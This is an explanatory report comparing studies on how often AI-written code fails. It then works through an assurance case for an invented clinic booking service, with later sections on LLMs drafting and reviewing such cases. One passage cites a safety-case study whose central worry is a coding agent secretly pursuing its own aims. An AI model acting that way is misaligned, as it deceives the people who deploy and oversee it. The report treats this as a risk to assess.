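| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit labels and author names | Commits in the same projects | Reverts, and commits just before a bug fix |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Labels, accounts and branch names on pull requests | Pull requests from the same repositories and periods | Changes that a tool traced to later bugs |
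| Mao and colleagues | Comments in the code | Older code from the same repositories | Scanner alerts and later changes |
| Xia and Miller | Commit labels | Lines added in the same repositories | Lines that people later changed, and why |

The two studies without a human comparison don't contradict the others, because AI tools can introduce thousands of flaws even if people introduce them at the same rate per change. The other four studies disagree with one another, and several differences between them could explain why.

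**Labelling.** Some of the "human" commits must be unlabelled AI work. If 30% of them were, and developers reverted those at Claude Code's rate of 1.1%, the true human rate would be 1.8% instead of the measured 1.6%, and Claude Code's advantage would be larger than measured. But if people mostly leave the labels off careless AI work, the labelled commits are better than AI commits overall, and the comparison makes AI code look better than it is.

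**Task mix.** Bug fixes made up 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human ones. Developers may rarely revert bug fixes, which would lower Claude Code's revert rate even if its work were no better. But the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if developers never reverted bug fixes and reverted all other commits equally often, it would lower Claude Code's rate by only 23%, not the observed 32%. The measured task mix also depends on whether researchers look at pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests that had a clear type, but only 21% of its direct commits.

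**Project type.** Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a high revert rate because people often use it in new projects, where they try things and throw them away. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, whose maintainers may review changes more carefully than most.

**Outcome measure.** A team can repair a bad change instead of reverting it, so code with a low revert rate may still have a high repair rate. Mao and colleagues found fewer alerts and more repairs in the same body of AI code. Lines that stay unchanged may be good, or they may be unused.

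The result can also depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only three did, no more than expected by chance. The clinic's count has the same problem, because the full disk is one event that can look like thousands.

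Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, stayed unchanged for longer than human code under almost every method, though the size of the difference varied. Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on how researchers separate bug fixes from other changes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with it about as well as a second person did. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. One of them checked 100 commits by hand and found close agreement.

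Taken together, the studies don't support a general claim that AI-written code fails more or less often after release than human-written code. The differences between agents and between projects seem at least as large as the difference between AI and people. Most of the data also predates the current models.

### What would settle it?

A better study would record who or what wrote each change as it was written, along with the model version and how much a person later edited the change. A company could get this information from its own tools' logs instead of relying on labels. The study would also sort tasks by type and difficulty before work starts, then assign them to people or agents at random so that agents don't get the easier work.

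For each change, the study would also need to record:

- how long people spent reviewing it, and which tests ran
- when it reached users, and how often they ran the code
- every revert, repair and incident over a fixed period such as a year, with its severity
- a person's judgement of whether the change caused the problem, made without knowing who wrote it.

Researchers should publish their analysis plan beforehand and follow it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) is a sensible starting point because it compares code within the same repository, gives every pull request equal weight and reports each agent's results separately.

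The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revert rates of 1.1% and 1.6%, researchers would need about 8,300 changes in each group, and more if changes in the same repository tend to fail together. Serious incidents are much rarer. If they follow one in 10,000 human changes and two in 10,000 AI changes, each group would need about 235,000 changes. Few organisations outside the largest technology companies have that many, and several of those companies have a stake in the result because they sell coding agents.

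## Putting the evidence together: a worked assurance case

The clinic can't wait for a study of 235,000 changes before it decides whether to install the next release. It has test results, an audit report and a few weeks of monitoring data, which different people produced for different purposes. An assurance case connects this evidence to the claims the clinic cares about and shows which parts of a claim have no evidence.

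### How to build one

An assurance case starts with a top claim, and its author asks what would have to be true for that claim to hold. The answers become sub-claims, which the author breaks down in the same way until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them and why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. Assumptions are statements the author takes as given. Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence.

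Many authors draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram explains a step in the argument, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has left unsupported for now. Each rectangle may hold only one claim, and the arrows may not form a loop, so a claim can't support itself. According to the standard, using GSN "does not establish the truth" of an argument.

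In *Assurance 2.0*, a method for making the argument stricter, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive where possible, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. This often takes an extra statement, or side claim. For example, to conclude that no record leaks because the login and the access check are sound, the argument also needs the side claim that records have no other way out. An author who can't yet support a side claim can write "something missing here" in its place, which keeps the gap visible.

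Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence, as when an audit turns out to cover an older version. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a patient reports seeing a stranger's letter. The case is complete when the team has answered or openly accepted every doubt it found, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

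### An invented booking service

Everything about the service in this example is invented, including the numbers. Coding agents wrote most of its 60,000 lines. Patients use it to book appointments and read their own records. Release 3.6.0 is the first in which they log in through another company's login service. The supplier ran it at ten of its 40 clinics from 2 to 27 November 2026 and now wants to install it at the other 30. It makes two claims:

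- No patient can read another patient's record.
- Fewer than 1 booking in 10,000 fails.

Both claims apply to release 3.6.0 running on the clinics' own servers with the supplier's configuration. A booking fails if the patient gets an error, or gets a confirmation for an appointment that isn't in the clinic's diary. The threat model covers anyone with a patient's login who tries to see more than they should, but excludes clinic staff and stolen passwords.

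The two claims need separate arguments, because a good record on bookings is no evidence about privacy. In outline, the case looks like this:

```
No patient can read another patient's record
  - The login service links each session to the right patient
      Evidence: none
  - Every page that shows a record calls the access-control module
      Evidence: audit
  - The module refuses requests for other patients' records
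      Evidence: audit, tests with planted faults
  - The running program is the one the auditors and testers examined
      Evidence: signed build record
  - Side claim: a record can't reach another patient in any other way
      Evidence: threat model, audit

Fewer than 1 booking in 10,000 fails
  - No booking failed during the staged release
      Evidence: 30,000 monitored bookings
  - The nightly check would have noticed a failure
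      Evidence: log of every run, 20 deliberate failures
  - Those bookings are typical of the ones to come
      Evidence: ten clinics over four weeks
```

### What each piece of evidence supports

The team planted 480 faults that change what the program does, and its tests caught 412 of them, a mutation score of 86%. The overall score doesn't show that the tests are weaker in the access-control module, which protects records. They caught 31 of the 40 faults planted there, or 78%, compared with 87% in the rest of the program.

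One of the nine removed the ownership check from the page that prints appointment letters. Every test still passed, because no test tries to open a letter as a patient it doesn't belong to.

Outside auditors spent ten days on the release. They read all 400 lines of the access-control module, found 23 pages and downloads that show records, confirmed that each one calls the module, and reported no critical findings. The contract excluded the login service because it belongs to another company.

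That exclusion matters because the module compares the patient number on a record with the patient number that the login service supplies. Couples often share an email address, as do parents and children. If the login service mixes up two people who share an address, the numbers will still match and the module will show the wrong person's record.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between a true claim and a false one. One measure they discuss is:

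(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance if the claim is false. Suppose the auditors would report no critical findings 95% of the time if the module is sound and 20% of the time if it has a critical flaw. The measure is then 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65, where 1 is the maximum. For the login service it is 0, because a clean report was equally likely whether or not the login worked. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers and prefer to rate evidence as low, medium or high, but the question is just as useful without numbers.

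In the staged release, the ten clinics took 30,000 bookings in 20 working days, and none failed. By the formula in the previous section, this puts the 95% upper bound just below 1 in 10,000, with only 44 bookings to spare. The bound therefore stays below 1 in 10,000 only if the nightly check, which compares confirmations with the clinics' diaries, ran every night. If it had skipped two nights without anyone noticing, only 27,000 bookings would count and the bound would be 1.1 in 10,000.

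*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes failures in the checks on a real healthcare platform. An operator with no formal software training used coding agents to build the platform, which handles scheduling, notes and payroll. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Another tool misclassified slow but normal work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

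The operator learned to recreate a failure on purpose and check whether the test detected it. The fictional supplier did the same by deleting 20 confirmed appointments from the diaries, and the nightly check reported all 20. The check's log also shows 20 complete runs.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with four public security references that she hadn't consulted when building the checks. Her checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. The supplier could use such a comparison to look for other ways a record might reach the wrong patient, though a full match wouldn't prove the list is complete.

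### Which doubts remain?

| Doubt | Status | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody independent has examined how the login service tells patients apart | Open | Three more audit days, including tests with shared email addresses |
| The tests missed nine planted faults in the access-control module | Open, though the auditors read the module themselves | About a day to write the missing tests |
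| The same AI model wrote the code and the tests | Partly answered by the auditors' reading | Expected results from clinic staff |
| The nightly check might have missed a failed booking | Answered | The log and the 20 deliberate failures |
| Bookings can fail together when the whole service is down | Open: 20 good days still allow outages on up to 14% of days | Several more months of use, or a claim that leaves out outages |
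| No booking was for a date after the clocks change | Accepted, with an expiry date | Tests with simulated dates |

The claim expires on 30 January 2027 because the supplier has no evidence about bookings for appointments after the clocks go forward on 28 March. Patients can book eight weeks ahead, so they will be able to choose those appointments from 31 January.

### Hold the release or narrow the claim

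The privacy claim fails Assurance 2.0's test, because a mix-up in the login service is a credible doubt that would change the conclusion. When evidence is inadequate, SCSC advises authors to be honest about its limits and to scope the claim accordingly. The supplier could honestly claim this much:

- If the login service identifies the patient correctly, no patient can read another patient's record through release 3.6.0.
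- Apart from outages of the whole service, fewer than 1 booking in 10,000 fails, until 30 January 2027.

The narrower privacy claim leaves the clinic responsible for checking the login. That may suit a clinic with its own evidence about the login service, for instance because a nearby hospital has tested it. For the others, the supplier should hold the release until the auditors have spent three days on the login, because a short delay does much less harm than a privacy leak that no rollback can undo.

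The ten clinics already running 3.6.0 have the same gap. The supplier should tell them now and offer to restore the old release with the old login. It should have settled this question before the staged release, since patients at those clinics have been exposed to the risk for four weeks.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reached a similar point with another invented example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A company wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, and the main worry is that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. Of the 18 defeaters they listed, one no longer applied and 17 were unresolved. They then changed the decision from deploying the agent to paying for more controls and evidence.

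One of their open defeaters was that nobody had derived the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000. The booking service has the same problem. At 150 bookings per clinic per day, 40 clinics take 30,000 a week, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means three failed bookings a week. The clinics should decide whether that rate is acceptable before anyone spends money on proving that the service meets it.

### A two-page disclosure beside a benchmark report

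The full case would include the audit report, the test results and the monitoring logs. Few people would read all of it, so the supplier can put the main points on two pages.

| | Disclosure for the invented service | Typical benchmark report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object assessed | The booking service | An AI model, usually inside one agent program |
| Version | Release 3.6.0, with its hash and configuration | The model's name, often without its settings |
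| Setting | Ten clinics' own servers, 2 to 27 November 2026 | Old issues from public software projects |
| Threat model | Anyone with a patient's login who tries to see other records | None |
| Method | 480 planted faults, a ten-day audit, 30,000 monitored bookings | Hidden tests on a fixed set of tasks |
| Who checked | A named audit firm; the supplier ran the tests and monitoring | Usually the company that built the model |
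| Failures found | 68 planted faults missed, nine of them in access control; no critical audit findings; no failed bookings | The share of tasks not solved, rarely with details |
| What is excluded | The login service, clinic staff, stolen passwords, outages, and appointments after the clocks change | Seldom stated |
| Expiry date | 30 January 2027, or sooner if the code, configuration or login service changes | None |

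The stakeholders from the first section need different rows. A buyer should start with the setting and the exclusions, and stop there if the clinic's own setup doesn't match. The security officer should begin with the threat model. Operators need the version and the expiry date to compare with what is running. Maintainers can use the failures as a list of tests to write. A regulator will first want to know who checked the service and how.

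Insurers should also start with the exclusions, because all 40 clinics would depend on the same unexamined login service. An incident investigator should start with the version and then read the exclusions, since a part that nobody examined is a sensible place to look. Patients mainly need the exclusions in plain words, such as "No independent expert has checked our login."

### Written to persuade

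The supplier's sales team could accurately summarize the same evidence as "Independent auditors found no critical flaws, our tests catch 86% of planted faults, and 30,000 bookings went through without a single failure." Readers would not guess from this summary that nobody had checked the login.

Engineers have complained about such documents for years. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recall the terms "paper safety", for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision, and "shelf-ware", for one that nobody opens after approval. They also discuss Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for advanced AI, who thinks the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that teams should start the case when development starts, base it on a systematic search for hazards, and maintain it until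 the system goes out of use. The team can then still change the design when there is a gap in the argument.

That is good advice, but a buyer usually can't tell whether a supplier followed it or wrote the case the week before the sale. A buyer can also ask for the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which someone argues as strongly as possible that the top claim is false. For the booking service, the countercase could be short and would begin with the login. Someone outside the supplier's team should write it, and the disclosure should include any objections the supplier couldn't answer.

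### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A clinic manager may want the supplier's confidence expressed as a percentage. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, mostly by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence and combining these probabilities up the diagram. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work on real cases and found that they distrusted these calculations and mostly relied on review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. The 19 came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may not be typical.

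There are good reasons for the distrust. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such methods and mostly failed or got implausible results. Small doubts also add up. If the supplier were 95% sure of each of the five statements under the privacy claim, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The 95% for the login would also be a guess, since no evidence supports it.

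A simpler method is to calculate the share of known defeaters that the team has resolved. For the booking service, that is two out of six, if an accepted defeater counts as resolved. But a team that searches harder and finds a seventh defeater gets a worse score, so buyers who compared suppliers this way would favour those that had searched less.

Even supporters of Assurance 2.0 are cautious about expressing confidence as a number. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework's probabilities to advanced AI and leaves open whether they are worth the effort. It seems better to give the clinic manager the list of open doubts than a percentage.

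### What if the code changes every day?

According to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*, an assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Such a case is hard to keep up to date even when people make only a few changes a month. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes that people manage. All three assumptions may fail when agents write the code. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important tools for systems built this way, but says they should record the events that would invalidate them.

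The supplier can do this by listing the files and settings that each sub-claim depends on. When one of them changes, the build server marks the sub-claim as out of date. If agents make 300 changes a month and six of them affect the access-control module or a page that shows records, the supplier only has to recheck the privacy argument for those six. The supplier also has to keep the list up to date, because an agent might add a page that shows records but isn't on the list yet.

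Some changes should stop work altogether. In the robot example, a newer version of the AI model cannot merge code until the company has repeated its validation. The supplier could also send clinics one release a month instead of one a day. That would delay new features but give the team time to renew the assurance case for each release.

### Cases written and reviewed by AI

Much of the cost of an assurance case is in writing and reviewing it, work that some have proposed giving to language models. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), written for NASA, reviewed 14 works on the idea. Eight had tested whether it worked, and none had demonstrated that it did. Four had tested models on how the notation works, though the answers are in manuals on the web. Six had checked whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that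 people had written. In one of these, a model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small and already public, so the models might have seen them in training.

Graydon and Lehman call the tools "experimental" and list 14 questions researchers still need to answer, such as whether people would notice evidence against a model-written claim. They also suggest comparing the tools with simpler help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Newer models probably write better arguments than those in the review, but Graydon and Lehman's main objection still applies. They argue that the hard part of a case is the thinking, and that people may be tempted to skip it when a tool does the writing.

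In later work, Yu and colleagues had four models review four published cases and collected 960 reviews. The reviews identified some real gaps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged an unsupported claim about preventing overdoses in the case for an infusion pump. But some reviews referred to parts of a case that didn't exist, and the models hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

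People also disagree about what makes a good defeater. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had rated each one, and their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a similar scale. A program trained mainly on the defeaters they agreed about reached an accuracy score (F1) of about 0.84. But it gave 86 of the 92 disputed defeaters the top mark for reasoning, so it may have learned little more than which mark was most common.

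Many small companies will have to document their own compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, which gives them a reason to want this kind of automation. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an agent search the documents of a wildfire-monitoring system and write 70 assurance cases for seven of the act's requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in those cases, 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 are also useful because they may reveal missing paperwork.

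A claim can cite a document that doesn't support it. Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a second model to check for this, and it was right 88% of the time on a test of only 24 examples. In a separate exercise, the product's owner, who is also a co-author, judged 42% of its answers technically correct. The paper states that the system can't guarantee success in a legal audit.

For now, it makes sense to let models look for missing evidence and suggest doubts, while a person writes the argument and decides which doubts matter. The supplier can test an AI reviewer by planting faults in the case. For example, it could delete the login sub-claim, or cite the audit as evidence for that sub-claim, and check whether the reviewer flags the fault.

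The person who signs also has to understand the case. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI-written case can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands it. They propose that decision-makers write a short statement of what they understand and what they don't, and back it up by answering questions. A clinic manager might have to explain what happens if the login service confuses two patients. The researchers drafted such questions for their robot example but haven't yet tried them on anyone.
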